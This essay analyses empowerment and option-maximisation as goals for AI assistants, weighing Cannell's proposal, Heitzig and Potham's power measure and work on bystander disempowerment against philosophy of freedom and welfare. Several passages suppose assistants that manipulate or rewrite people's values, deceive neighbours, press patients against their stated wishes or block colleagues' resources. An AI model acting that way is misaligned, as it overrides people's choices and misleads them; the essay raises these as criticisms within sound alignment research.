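He also argues against trying to learn V in detail, because people's values change and any error in modelling them grows over time. A helper that allows for this will be very uncertain about what someone will want in the distant future, and he thinks that serving such a wide range of possible goals amounts to empowering her. A helper that committed to one guess might lock her into values she would otherwise have outgrown.

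The theorems of Turner and colleagues support only part of this. In their example of a forked corridor, someone who wants the best room and someone who wants only power will usually both turn right, where there are two rooms to choose from. After that, their plans differ. The first person enters one of the rooms, but the second, if she is allowed to wait, stays outside forever, because entering either room would leave her with nothing more to choose.

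When critics pressed him on this, Cannell conceded that empowerment approximates only what people want in the long term, beyond "some reasonable future time cutoff". A helper would have to learn short-term wants from people themselves. He still counts this as progress because he thinks short-term wants are much easier to model.

### A theorem linking empowerment to reward

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers and colleagues proved a formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward, under explicit assumptions. To their knowledge, no earlier work had done so.

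In their model, a person has a reward function that the assistant doesn't know. At each step she acts, and s⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later time, on average about a hundred steps ahead if γ is 0.99. Let 𝓔 be her effective empowerment: the mutual information between each of her actions and s⁺, given everything that has happened so far, added up over time with later terms discounted by γ. Let J be the discounted reward she collects, averaged over all the reward functions she might have and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Then, for γ close enough to 1,

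√𝓔 ≤ (β/e) · J, or equivalently J² ≥ (e/β)² · 𝓔.

Here e is about 2.718, and β measures how reliably she picks the better of her available actions. Over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of her average reward.

Suppose a person has a β of 10, and 𝓔 is measured with natural logarithms instead of base 2. If 𝓔 is 0.25, her average reward is at least 0.14. If an assistant raises 𝓔 to 1, that minimum rises to 0.27. But her average reward could still fall from 0.6 to 0.4, since both figures are above the minimum. The theorem therefore doesn't show that increasing effective empowerment always makes people better off, even on average.

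Myers and colleagues first assume that a fixed amount of reward is divided among all the states of the world, with every division equally likely, so that no state is more likely than any other to be the one the person values most. They say that the argument also works under some other assumptions about which divisions are likely, but that in general it needs a correction favouring the states that people are more likely to want. To make that correction, an assistant would have to know something about what people want, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

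The proof also assumes that the person and the assistant can behave in some way that gives her a chance of eventually reaching every state. This allows it to treat the distant future as independent of where she is now. The assumption is reasonable for a video game that restarts after every round, but much less so for a human life, where dying, having a child or missing a funeral can't be undone.

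The final assumption is that the person chooses better actions more often than worse ones. The probability that she chooses an action is proportional to e raised to the power of β times its expected reward. If one of two actions has an expected reward 0.5 higher than the other, and β is 4, she picks the better one 88% of the time. As β approaches zero, she chooses almost at random.

The proof considers what an observer could learn from the person's actions. Over a long period, the observer can't learn more from them about where she will end up than about what she wants, because her goal is the only lasting connection between her actions and where she ends up. Her actions reveal what she wants only if some of them serve her goal better than others, since otherwise she would choose at random. So if her actions carry information about the distant future, they must also affect her reward.

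This reasoning depends on her knowing roughly what her actions lead to. A commenter under Cannell's essay imagines an assistant that forces someone to sit in front of a box. The box encrypts whatever she does and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Counted in bits, she has enormous control, but she has no idea how to get anything she wants. Cannell mentions a milder case, in which typing some sequence of characters now would give you billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and a naive calculation counts that money as already yours. He suggests counting only the states that a person could realistically find a way to reach. This seems right, and it means a helper has to understand what she knows as well as what she can physically do.

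Myers and colleagues trained an assistant to raise effective empowerment. In all three kitchens of the cooking game *Overcooked*, it did better than an assistant that tried to infer its partner's rewards. The partner was a program and the game has a single score, so the experiment did not test how well the method works with goals as varied as people's.

### A rail pass or a plane ticket

The assumption that goals are evenly spread can reverse the helper's decision. Suppose Nadia might want to visit any of sixteen towns, and her uncle can afford one of two presents. Act X is to buy her a rail pass, which covers eight of the towns. Act Y is to buy her a plane ticket to one town that the pass doesn't cover. The table gives the probability that she can get where she wants to go.

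| What her uncle assumes | X: rail pass, 8 towns | Y: plane ticket, 1 town |
|---|---|---|
| All sixteen towns are equally likely | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| The ticket's town has 90% of the weight | at most 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the second row, the pass reaches 0.1 only if all the remaining weight falls on its eight towns. If that weight is spread evenly over the other fifteen towns, its value is about 0.05.

Her uncle doesn't have to be nearly so sure for the ticket to be better. Let q be the weight he puts on the ticket's town, with the rest spread evenly. The ticket is better when

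q > (1 − q) · 8/15, which means q > 8/23, or about 0.35.

If Nadia's sister is getting married in that town on Saturday, he can surely be that confident. But whatever he knows about the wedding, the pass gives Nadia 3 bits of empowerment and the ticket gives her none, because the calculation doesn't include her wishes.

Even if he knew nothing about her, his ignorance wouldn't justify treating each destination as equally likely to be the one she wants, because the probabilities would depend on how he counted destinations. Suppose the ticket's town is a large city, and he counts each of its forty districts separately. The ticket now offers forty options and the pass still offers eight. John Maynard Keynes discussed this kind of difficulty in 1921, as a problem for the principle that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them.

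Cannell's point about changing values gives some support to spreading probability evenly over possible goals when the helper is planning for the very distant future. Nobody can say what Nadia's great-grandchildren will want to do with their weekends. But we can be quite sure that they won't want to starve, so even a very uncertain guess about their goals can treat some as likelier than others.

Cannell writes that the values that differ most from empowerment, which an empowering helper would neglect, are also the most likely to change. Steven Byrnes, another commenter under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, replies that those values determine whether the future is worth having, so people care very much how they change. Cannell expects a varied and complex society to emerge anyway, because evolution produced all our present values by selecting for something as simple as reproductive success.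 That may happen, but evolution also produced parasites that eat their hosts alive, and Cannell doesn't explain why the process that shapes the future society should favour what we value.

### Spending options

Charlie Steiner objects that an assistant that only wants him to be powerful would oppose his using that power, because he might use it up. Another commenter gives the examples of tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree. These people want to commit themselves even though doing so leaves them able to do less. Myers and colleagues make a similar point about their own method. A family that has a child can go to far fewer places on holiday, yet nobody wants an assistant that stops people from having children.

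Cannell replies that most apparent spending is an exchange. The tourist on the submarine gives up money and gets knowledge and a good story to tell, which improves her standing with other people. Dinner with friends turns money into friendship, which is also a source of power. He accepts that some spending is not an exchange, such as an expensive meal eaten at home alone. An assistant that maximised only the diner's empowerment would always oppose that meal, and he would leave such decisions to a model of the diner's short-term wants.

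The reply about exchanges allows the right choices, but for an odd reason. Nadia may go to the wedding as long as going strengthens a useful connection. If her sister is about to emigrate and will never be able to do anything for her again, the assistant has to recommend the rail pass, even though most people would think the emigration a particularly good reason to attend.

The same commenter also cites the copilot that hovered when Du and colleagues gave its empowerment bonus too much weight. Cannell answers that hovering maximises options only over a short period, and that an assistant with a long horizon would land if the craft had limited fuel, a crash killed the pilot, and a successful landing let her live on for years. This is correct, but once she has landed, the assistant has the same reason to oppose the next thing that would use up her options. The commenter remarks that extending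 the horizon makes the assistant less short-sighted but leads it to hoard options.

Hoarding may not serve even the long-term part of what people want. Nadia's savings, for example, grow by 3% a year, she will spend them all at one time, and the value of what she buys is proportional to its price. With γ at 0.98 per year, each further year of waiting multiplies the present value of her purchase by 1.03 × 0.98, or about 1.009. However long she has waited, she would do slightly better to wait another year. If she always does so, she never buys anything. By her own values this is the worst possible plan, although it keeps her purchasing power highest. If she were impatient enough, she would have spent the money, so more patience doesn't always bring the two plans in Cannell's formula closer together.

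One of the two repairs Cannell has suggested is to match the assistant's discount rate to the person's, so that it would sometimes sacrifice options in the distant future for options sooner. This helps if she wants cash for a trip this summer and her money is in a pension. It doesn't help with the meal, because at any discount rate the assistant values only her options, such as having the money tonight, and not her eating the dinner or enjoying anything else.

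The other repair is to set a date at which her options are measured. An assistant that maximises the options she has on 1 January 2048 has no reason to object to how she uses them afterwards. Family trusts work this way. A trustee may refuse to let a boy of seventeen spend his inheritance on a motorbike, then hand over the whole sum on his eighteenth birthday and have no further say. The arrangement is sensible when the beneficiary is young and the date is near. An adult whose assistant opposed every holiday until 2048 would be right to complain, and if someone kept postponing the date, she would never be free to use her options.

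### Changing the person

An assistant that opposes people using up their options to get what they want also has a reason to change what they want. Steiner compares the way a person's values develop to water running downhill. Some streams end in a nearby pond, but many rivers reach the same ocean, where the water keeps no trace of its source. He fears that an assistant would persuade or rewrite him into wanting power for its own sake, and would do the same to a sadist or a machine that wanted only paperclips, so that all three ended up with the same values.

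Cannell replies that an assistant built to empower a person has no incentive to alter her long-term values, because power serves those values whatever they are. The assistant must also keep her recognisably the same person, since otherwise it would be empowering somebody else. Steiner answers that this requirement only limits the changes, and that the assistant would still change her as much as its test of identity allowed.

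Cannell then partly accepts a reworded version of the charge, that without some protection for her identity, the assistant would try to remove the practical differences between her and the "maximally longtermist version" of her. This doesn't worry him much, because he expects that people with more knowledge and more time to think would care more about the long term anyway. He also expects the assistant to preserve or improve fun, since he thinks much of what we enjoy is practice at gaining control.

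This seems a larger concession than he suggests. A father might give up a promotion to spend a year at home while his daughter is small. A more patient version of him might take the promotion and see her at weekends. The two men may agree about every fact and have the same hopes for her future, but they have different views about what a life is for. If an assistant turned the first man into the second, it would have changed his values, even if it called the change an adjustment to his discount rate.

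Byrnes raises the more drastic case of an assistant that spends Monday brainwashing someone to be hungrier for power. Cannell replies that a machine more capable than she is could make her rich more easily by doing the work itself. This is plausible if the assistant is only replacing her own effort. But she could still give away whatever it earned for her, so it would have a reason to change her as well. Cannell concedes that using clever words to steer people towards greater empowerment would be an easy early gain, and that our minds might later become the main limit on our power, at which point the assistant would aim to alter them too. He thinks the alterations would probably be in our long-term interest. But if they included making us care more about the long term, we would be judging them by a standard that the assistant had helped to install.

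The strength of this incentive depends on which quantity the assistant maximises. The original formula counts everything a person could do, so wanting more power does not raise her score at any one moment. But an assistant whose goal includes her score next year has to predict what she will do in the meantime, and she will have kept more of her options if she wants power more.

Effective empowerment gives the assistant a more direct incentive to change the person's behaviour, because it depends on how she actually behaves. The lift passenger who habitually pressed "up" had about 0.21 bits of effective empowerment. An assistant could raise this to 0.53 by persuading her to press "down" half the time, although she has no reason to go to the basement. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because Myers and colleagues assume the assistant can't affect the person's goals.

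### Paternalism about options

Giving someone more options seems like the opposite of paternalism, which Dworkin defined in 1972 as, roughly, interfering with a person's liberty for her own good. A helper who doesn't know a person's goals has no view of the good life to impose on her. Myers and colleagues compare such a helper to a good parent, who prepares a child to make important decisions rather than dictating the best outcome.

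However, a helper who maximises a person's options will want to interfere whenever that person tries to give one up. John Stuart Mill, who rejected nearly all paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859), made an exception for a man who wants to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to end it. Dworkin drew from this the narrow principle that we may interfere with someone to preserve a wider range of freedom for her. The choice in Mill's example is total and irrevocable, but a helper who maximised options would apply the same reasoning to marrying, having a baby or deciding on dinner, and would object more strongly the more bits of empowerment each choice removed.

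JenniferRM, another of Cannell's critics, asks what would happen if she decided she had had enough of life after five hundred years of climbing mountains and proving theorems. Cannell answers that an assistant that maximised only her empowerment would never want her to give up. In a later reply he defends this with the case of Bob, a contented man who becomes suicidal when a cosmic ray causes a brain tumour. Before the tumour, Bob would have wanted someone to prevent this, and afterwards he would probably accept a cure if one existed.

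Most people would agree that Bob's friends should protect him, but the example is convincing because of what Bob wanted before he fell ill and would want again if he recovered, not because of how many options he has. That reasoning doesn't carry over to a woman with incurable cancer who has thought for months about a third course of chemotherapy and would rather go home. Her mind is clear, but because the treatment might give her more weeks, and so more options, an assistant that maximised her options would still press her to accept it.

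The argument from unknown goals can't justify that pressure, because she has told everyone what she wants. Similarly, if Nadia spends her own money on the plane ticket, her uncle learns where she wants to go. The weight he puts on that town should rise far above 0.35, and the reasoning that once favoured the rail pass now favours the ticket. A helper who promotes options because they will probably be useful to her can easily accept this change. A helper whose only goal is her options can't, since nothing it learns about her wishes changes which present gives her more options. The argument therefore supports only the weak version of the substitution claim, that options are one of the things a caring person promotes.

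JenniferRM's remedy is consent. The assistant would say what it thinks might empower her, ask whether she would like to try it, and do nothing without her permission. Cannell suggests instead that once an assistant has made someone powerful enough, the assistant's wishes may no longer matter. JenniferRM replies that if she has to overpower it or negotiate with it to get something she might validly want, the proposal has already failed. Cannell answers that she wouldn't need to negotiate, because such an assistant already wants to give her more options and power. But in JenniferRM's example she wants to give up options, and by Cannell's own account the assistant would oppose that. Under a rule of consent, Nadia could go to the wedding and the patient could go home. The rule works less well against an assistant that is good at persuasion, because the clever words Cannell expects it to use could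 also win a person's consent.

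## What a measure of options leaves out of welfare

Requiring consent would stop a helper from forcing options on people, but a helper who counts only options may still overlook what people need. Suppose A has unlocked the door and B then develops an illness that causes her severe pain without limiting her movement. She can still reach sixteen cells, so her empowerment is still 4 bits, even though her life has become much worse.

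One could reply that B perceives the pain, and that the calculation left it out only because it counted her position alone. An outcome could instead include both the cell she is in and whether she is in pain.

| B's condition | Outcomes she can bring about | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Cured for good | 16 cells, without pain | 4 bits |
| Incurably ill | 16 cells, in pain | 4 bits |
| Ill, with a switch that turns the pain on and off | 16 cells, with or without pain | 5 bits |

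A helper who maximises B's empowerment has no reason to prefer the cure to the illness, and would rather give her the switch than the cure. The switch would do B no harm, since she would presumably turn the pain off and leave it off, but it is no better for her than the cure. It scores higher only because it also allows sixteen outcomes in which she is in agony.

A better reply for the defender is that pain nearly always limits people. Someone with a migraine can't read, drive or follow a conversation, so a helper concerned with her options would want to treat it. This is true, and it gives such a helper reason to treat many illnesses. But on this view pain is bad only because of what it prevents. Suppose a surgeon can operate on B under a general anaesthetic, or can use drugs that paralyse her during the operation and erase her memory of it afterwards, though she would feel every cut. Either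 way, she can do nothing during the operation and the same things after it. If the anaesthetic carries even a tiny extra risk of death, a helper who counted only her options would advise against it.

### Ranking menus by their length

Economists had run into a similar problem before anyone defined empowerment. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to compare two sets of options by how much freedom they offer. They showed that three plausible assumptions leave only one answer. For a café menu, the assumptions are these:

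- Any two menus with a single item offer the same freedom, whatever the items are.
- A menu of two items offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Adding the same new item to two menus, or removing the same item from both, doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

One menu offers tea and coffee, and another offers vinegar and brine. Tea alone offers as much freedom as vinegar alone, and adding coffee to each makes tea and coffee equal to vinegar and coffee. Coffee alone also offers as much freedom as brine alone, and adding vinegar to each makes vinegar and coffee equal to vinegar and brine. So tea and coffee offer as much freedom as vinegar and brine. The same steps show that any two menus of equal length offer equal freedom, and the second assumption then ranks longer menus above shorter ones. A menu of vinegar, brine and seawater therefore offers more freedom than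 a menu of tea and coffee.

Without noise, empowerment ranks the menus in the same order, giving 1 bit to the tea and coffee and 1.58 bits to the three undrinkable liquids.

Amartya Sen objected in *Welfare, Preference and Freedom* (1991) that someone choosing among three dreadful things has less freedom than someone choosing among three splendid ones. Pattanaik and Xu describe their own counting principle as naive. Yet their assumption that all single-item menus rank equally is reasonable as a claim about freedom alone, since a customer who can have only tea has no more choice than one who can have only vinegar. It is false as a claim about welfare, because the customer with tea is better off.

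Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, found that the counting result depends mostly on this assumption. He weakened the other two, so that a second item may leave freedom unchanged but cannot reduce it, and adding an item to both menus can turn a difference into a tie. The rankings that survive still count items regardless of what the items are like, though some stop counting at a limit. With a limit of five, for example, a menu of five drinks offers as much freedom as a menu of fifty.

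Foster also examined rankings that do. The simplest judges a menu by the item the customer likes best. This solves the vinegar problem, but it makes the other items worthless. Foster's example is Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. On this ranking, she is no better off choosing engineering from a wide range of good careers than having it as her only option. If she isn't sure what she prefers, though, the other careers may be useful. One can then say that a menu offers at least as much freedom as another if, under every preference she might have, its best item is at least as good as the other menu's best item.

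This seems to be the right approach for a helper, but the result depends on which preferences the helper thinks possible. Hardly anyone prefers brine to tea, so the café with tea has the better menu. If the helper allows every possible order of preference, neither menu is better than the other, because some imaginable customer would want brine. Kenneth Arrow suggested in 1995 that one could assign each preference a probability and take an average. But Foster notes that if every order of preference is equally likely, this can lead back to counting options. Suppose there are three drinks, and a customer scores her favourite 3, the next 2 and the last 1. The best item on any one-drink menu then has an average score of 2, on any two-drink menu 2.67, and on the full menu 3. So the length of a menu is a good guide to its value when nothing is known about the customer's preferences, but something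 is always known about a real customer's preferences.

### Variety in what people choose

Suppes (1996), in *The nature and measurement of freedom*, proposed a measure even closer to empowerment. It is the entropy of the proportions in which people actually choose the alternatives. When one person chooses repeatedly and each choice reliably has its own outcome, this entropy equals her effective empowerment.

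Suppes applied the measure to American presidential elections. By popular vote, those of 1860 and 1912 rank as the freest, at 1.87 bits each, because several candidates won substantial shares. The election of 1964, which Lyndon Johnson won by a wide margin, ranks last at 0.98 bits. A critic could say that an open campaign makes an election free, however lopsided the result. Suppes partly accepts this, but expects that a measure based on results would usually agree with a direct study of the campaign. He is also sceptical of a process that is said to be free but never produces variety.

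He does not claim that more freedom, measured this way, is always better. An election with many equally popular candidates would score very high and might leave the country ungovernable. In a café where nine customers in ten order tea and the rest order coffee, the score is 0.47 bits. The owner could raise it to 1 bit by making the tea worse until half the customers ordered coffee.

Gerald Dworkin doubted that more choice is always better, and he also questioned the value of having options at all. He argued in 1982 that what is valuable in itself is being recognised as someone capable of choosing, which doesn't require many alternatives. A waiter who brings a regular customer her usual dish without asking gives her no choice, but he doesn't necessarily insult her. He probably would insult her by bringing her a children's menu, even if it listed more dishes than the standard one.

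Gustafsson (2020) writes in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* that it is fairly uncontroversial that freedom of choice tends to help people get better outcomes, but controversial that it has value of its own. Neither view is enough to establish the strong version of the substitution claim, that caring for someone consists entirely in promoting her options. If options are valuable only for the outcomes they lead to, a helper should care about the outcomes too. If options are also valuable in themselves, they may still be only one good among several, and B could have plenty of options while she is in agony.

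### Capability, well-being and agency

Sen's alternative, the capability approach, starts from what people are able to do and be. He calls these doings and beings functionings, and they include being well nourished, being able to read and taking part in the life of a community. A person's capability is the set of combinations of functionings she could achieve. Sen's best-known example compares someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. They may be equally undernourished, but the person fasting could eat, so she has a capability that the other lacks.

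So far this resembles empowerment, which also includes what a person could do but doesn't. But Sen counts only freedoms to achieve what people value and have reason to value. The thousand shades of the hospital patient's lamp add next to nothing to her capability, while the buttons for water, a painkiller and a nurse add a good deal. Somebody has to judge which freedoms matter. Sen left this largely to public discussion, and Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation and play.

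Sen also extended the idea to benefits that people receive without choosing them. If a public programme rids a district of malaria, its residents have made no decision, and they have lost one possible outcome, catching malaria. Sen held that they are still freer, because they are living as they would have chosen to live. G. A. Cohen replied in 1993 that this stretches the word "freedom" to cover a good that people receive without exercising any ability.

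Cohen seems right about the word "freedom", but the dispute hardly matters for the substitution claim, because neither reading supports a helper who counts outcomes. If Cohen is right, ending malaria is a benefit but not an option. If Sen is right, ending malaria increases freedom, but only in a sense that depends on what people would choose, and it reduces the number of outcomes they can bring about.

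Sen also distinguished a person's well-being from her agency, which covers everything she has reason to pursue, whether or not it is good for her. A doctor who could leave a besieged city may stay to treat the wounded, which serves her aims but damages her well-being. Sen applied the distinction to both freedom and achievement, so a person can gain freedom to pursue her aims without gaining any freedom to live well herself. If someone smuggles surgical instruments into the city, the doctor can do more of what she cares about, but she may end up even more exhausted.

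Empowerment is closer to agency than to well-being, since it measures what people can bring about and not what their lives are like. But it is a poor measure even of agency, because it ignores people's aims. If a doctor wants to treat patients, her medical instruments count for no more than a supply of paint that gives her as many options.

### From outcomes to goals

The capability approach partly inspired the measure that Heitzig and Potham propose in place of empowerment. It begins with a set of goals a person might have. Each goal is a set of states of the world in which she would have what she wanted. C is her goal-attainment capability, the discounted probability that she would reach a given goal if she pursued it. It equals 1 if she has reached the goal already and 0 if she never could. Her power in bits is then

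I = log₂ Σ C^ζ,

where the sum runs over all her possible goals and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1 that determines how much reliability matters.

Take ζ = 2. If a person could reach each of four goals half the time, then

I = log₂(4 × 0.5²) = log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

If instead she could reach two goals with certainty and the other two never, then

I = log₂(1² + 1² + 0² + 0²) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

With ζ = 1, both cases would give 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham rule out that value by taking as an axiom that a person gains power if some capability moves from a goal she is less likely to reach to one she is more likely to reach.

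Heitzig and Potham's main argument for setting ζ at 2 uses an appealing symmetry. Someone who can choose freely among k outcomes has log₂ k bits, so the prisoner with only one possible future has 0 bits. For the roulette player, each of the thirty-seven numbers has a probability of 1/37 whatever he does, and the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ 37. They suggest that chance has all the power here, so the player's score should be as far below zero as it would be above zero if he controlled the wheel. That requires ζ = 2, which gives him about −5.2 bits, whereas his empowerment is zero.

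It is less clear that the bonus for reliability makes anyone better off. A woman knows she will get one of four equally likely illnesses, but not which. One doctor always cures two of them and never the others, while another cures any of the four half the time. Her chance of recovery is one half with either, yet the first doctor gives her 1 bit more power. Reliability helps people make plans, so preferring it isn't foolish. But the preference has to rest on that benefit, because reliability doesn't raise her chance of getting what she wants.

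Basing the measure on C solves some of empowerment's problems. For example, someone in front of the box that encrypts her actions has very little power by Heitzig and Potham's measure, because C reflects how a person with her knowledge and habits would actually behave.

The measure also gives an assistant a reason to check instructions. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to book one of two trains, and 10% of the time she names the wrong one. If the assistant obeys at once, and each exchange reduces the value of success by 1%, her capability for either goal is 0.89. If it asks her once to confirm, and starts again when her answers don't match, her capability rises to 0.96. Asking a second time would lower it slightly, since she could make a mistake then too. Heitzig and Potham point out that an assistant that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask.

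### How long a menu should be

The same allowance for mistakes sets a limit on the number of options. Suppose an assistant offers a person k items, each of which satisfies a different possible goal. Her reliability is β, as in the theorem of Myers and colleagues, so she picks the item she wants with probability

C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

Every goal has the same C, so her power is

I = log₂ k + ζ log₂ e^β − ζ log₂(e^β + k − 1).

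A longer menu raises the first term, because there are more goals she might satisfy, and makes the last term more costly, because she is more likely to pick the wrong thing. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives

1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1), and therefore k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

For β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about 6.4, so the best menu has six items.

| Items on the menu | Chance that she gets the one she wants | Power |
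|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 bits |

This is an improvement on maximising empowerment, which would lead the assistant to offer as many items as it could. But the limit of six depends on the value chosen for ζ. With ζ = 1.5 the best menu would have about thirteen items, and as ζ approaches 1 the limit disappears. Even with six items, she picks the wrong one four times in ten. More careful people don't fare better, because the assistant offers them more items. Someone with β = 4 would get about 54 and choose wrongly 49% of the time. Such error rates might be tolerable for ice cream but would be alarming for medicines, and the formula treats both kinds of mistake simply as failures to reach the goal.

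Psychologists usually use "choice overload" to mean that people faced with many options put off choosing or feel less satisfied afterwards. In the best-known experiment, which Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000, shoppers in a California grocery passed a tasting table with either 6 or 24 jams. More people stopped at the larger display, but only 3% of them bought a jar, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

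Later work made the effect look much less dependable. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, though results varied widely. Alexander Chernev and colleagues argued in 2015 that overload does occur in some conditions, such as when the options are hard to compare or people don't know what they like. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that six options are better than twenty-four.

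When someone is overloaded with options, Heitzig and Potham's formula includes only the resulting mistakes. By this measure, a man who spends three weeks of anxious evenings comparing mortgages and then chooses the right one loses only a little, through discounting for the delay.

### Every state is somebody's possible goal

This measure also fails in the case of B's illness. Heitzig and Potham require that every possible state of the world satisfy at least one possible goal, and that power depend only on how many goals a person can reach at each level of capability, not on which ones. So being in agony in a particular cell is a possible goal, and it counts as much as being comfortable there. If each goal is to be in a particular cell, either with or without pain, the new formula gives B the same scores as the old one: 4 bits if she is cured, 4 if she is incurable and 5 if she has the switch.

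Combined with the preference for reliability, this can make things worse for B. Suppose she has a 40% chance of getting pain relief tonight if she tries for it, and an 80% chance of seeing her favourite television programme. A change in the nurses' rota reduces the first to 30% and raises the second to 90%. The sum of squares for these two goals rises from 0.80 to 0.90, so if nothing else changes, B has gained power.

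Heitzig and Potham deliberately leave the goals unweighted, for much the same reasons that Cannell gave against modelling people's values in detail. They want to test whether an assistant can be safe and useful without knowing anybody's actual goals. In an earlier version of the work, they call power "essential for wellbeing", which is a weaker claim than saying that wellbeing consists only of power.

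Choosing the set of goals still requires judgement. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the result can be distorted if some goals come in many more variations than others, and that someone could manipulate the set. They suggest avoiding this by making each possible state a separate goal. But then the thousand shades of the bedside lamp are a thousand goals, worth nearly 10 bits, while the three useful buttons are worth less than 1.6. If designers instead group all the shades into one goal, the buttons are worth more than the lamp, but only because the designers have decided that its colour doesn't matter much.

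Heitzig and Potham also mention weighting the goals by how likely a person is to have them, and updating the weights as the assistant learns about her. This would help B considerably. If we ignore the sixteen cells and give a weight of 0.999 to the goal of being free of pain and 0.001 to the goal of being in pain, the cure scores about ten bits more than the incurable illness, while the switch scores little more than a thousandth of a bit above the cure. They observe that such an assistant would lie between one that purely empowers people and one that serves their actual goals. But the improvement comes from knowing that people hate pain, which we couldn't learn by counting B's options.

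Even those weights describe what people want, which may not be what is good for them. A helper could give the right weight to a heroin addict's goal of getting his next dose and still harm him. Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to be cautious about giving people the means to hurt themselves, because an injury could reduce those people's power later. The assistant would have no such reason to be cautious about a drug that caused one night of agony but no lasting damage.

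Deception presents a similar problem. Heitzig and Potham expect that their assistant might give people false beliefs about how others will behave when accurate beliefs would make everyone less able to reach their goals. Two neighbours might repair a shared driveway together because the assistant has told each of them, falsely, that the other is eager to help. But many people think it is bad for someone to be wrong about who her friends are, even if she never finds out, and the assistant's score doesn't include that loss.

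### Whether losing control harms people

Still, some well-known experiments suggest that control matters a great deal to welfare. In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave pairs of dogs identical electric shocks. One dog in each pair could end the shock by pressing a panel with its head. The other dog's shocks stopped at the same moments, whatever it did. They later put each dog in a box where it could escape shocks by jumping over a barrier. The dogs that had been able to end the earlier shocks soon learned to jump, while most of their partners lay down and took the shocks. Both groups had received the same shocks earlier, so only the lack of control could explain the difference.

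In 1975 Seligman thought that the helpless animals had learned that their actions were useless, and that something similar happens in human depression. He and two colleagues revised this in 1978 because people respond differently to the same lack of control. Someone who blames a failed exam on her own stupidity is more likely to despair than someone who blames a badly written paper. In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed a larger part of the theory because of research on the brain. They now think that passivity is an animal's unlearned response to prolonged suffering, but that the animal can learn that it has control, which then protects it when things go badly again.

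The revision leaves control at least as important as before. But the dogs that did well had control over pain, and the experiments give no reason to think that a dog with many ways to change the colour of its cage but no way to stop the shocks would have done better than its partner.

People's beliefs about their control may also matter more than how much control they have. *Urban Stress* (1972), by David Glass and Jerome Singer, describes experiments in which volunteers worked through bursts of loud noise. Some had a button that would stop the noise, which the experimenters asked them to press only if they had to. Hardly anyone pressed it, but those who had it later persisted longer with difficult puzzles. This supports the idea behind empowerment that an unused option can be worth having. But a disconnected button would presumably have comforted them just as well, though it would have added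 no empowerment.

Richard Schulz found something similar in 1976, when he arranged for students to visit residents of a retirement home. Some residents chose when the visits took place, some only knew the times in advance, and some received visits without warning. Those who chose the times did better than those who had surprise visits, but only about as well as those who knew the times. The benefit seems to have come from being able to predict the visits, and choosing the times seems to have added little. When Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up the residents after the study had ended, those who had benefited most had declined sharply, so taking away what the visits had given them could do harm.

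Trendafilov and Murray-Smith's study, which linked low empowerment with frustration, is the most direct test of empowerment itself, but it is harder to interpret because, as Salge and Polani report, people also performed worse when they had less empowerment. The frustration might therefore come from failing at the task, and people with little control over something they didn't care about might not mind at all.

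Some hospital pumps give patients both pain relief and control by letting them press a button for a dose of painkiller, up to a safe limit. Trials comparing these pumps with injections from nurses have generally found that patients with the pump report somewhat less pain and more satisfaction, although they tend to use more of the drug. Giving the pump to a patient recovering from an operation is kind, but the man in the hospice is too weak to press the button, so the nurse would have to give him the morphine herself.

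## How to weigh one person's options against another's

The nurse who brings the dying man his morphine has other patients, and one of them has to wait while she sits with him. Most proposals for promoting another being's empowerment describe one helper and one person to help, and they give the helper no guidance about anyone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* gives an everyday example of what can go wrong. A manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the few meeting rooms and the best times of day, so she can meet whomever she likes while her colleagues struggle to meet at all. The assistant can cause this without aiming to, because it treats the colleagues' diaries as part of its surroundings.

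Giving every colleague an assistant would not solve the problem. If Ruth and Omar each had one that maximised its owner's options, the assistants would compete for the heater, and Ruth and Omar would still have only about 0.78 bits each. A rule for serving one person may be very good for that person, but to be an ethics it also has to cover what to do when helping one person leaves another worse off.

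### What happens to a bystander

To measure that cost, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* compares two assistants in the same surroundings, a trained one that serves a user and a reference assistant. Let J be a bystander's effective empowerment added up over a whole episode, with later steps discounted. Bystander disempowerment is then

D = J(with the reference assistant) − J(with the trained assistant).

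If D is greater than zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. In the experiments, the reference assistant acted at random.

The researchers also prove a condition under which this must happen. Call an action a trade-off if, compared with the reference, it raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be the discounted number of extra times that the trained assistant chooses such actions, and let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else it does differently. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander whenever

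ηδ > ε.

For example, if ten extra trade-offs each take at least 0.2 bits from the bystander, he loses at least 2 bits. If he gains at most 1.5 bits in other ways, he ends up at least half a bit worse off. The condition does not depend on the size of the user's gain, so an assistant could take a great deal from a bystander to improve the user's position slightly.

To see how often the assistant disempowers bystanders, the researchers generated 400 layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walked to a goal and received a new one on arrival. The assistant could move boxes, which might clear or block someone's path. One version of the assistant learned to maximise the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps, while another inferred the user's goal and helped her reach it. Neither accounted for the bystander's empowerment.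 The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander, with 100 layouts for each row.

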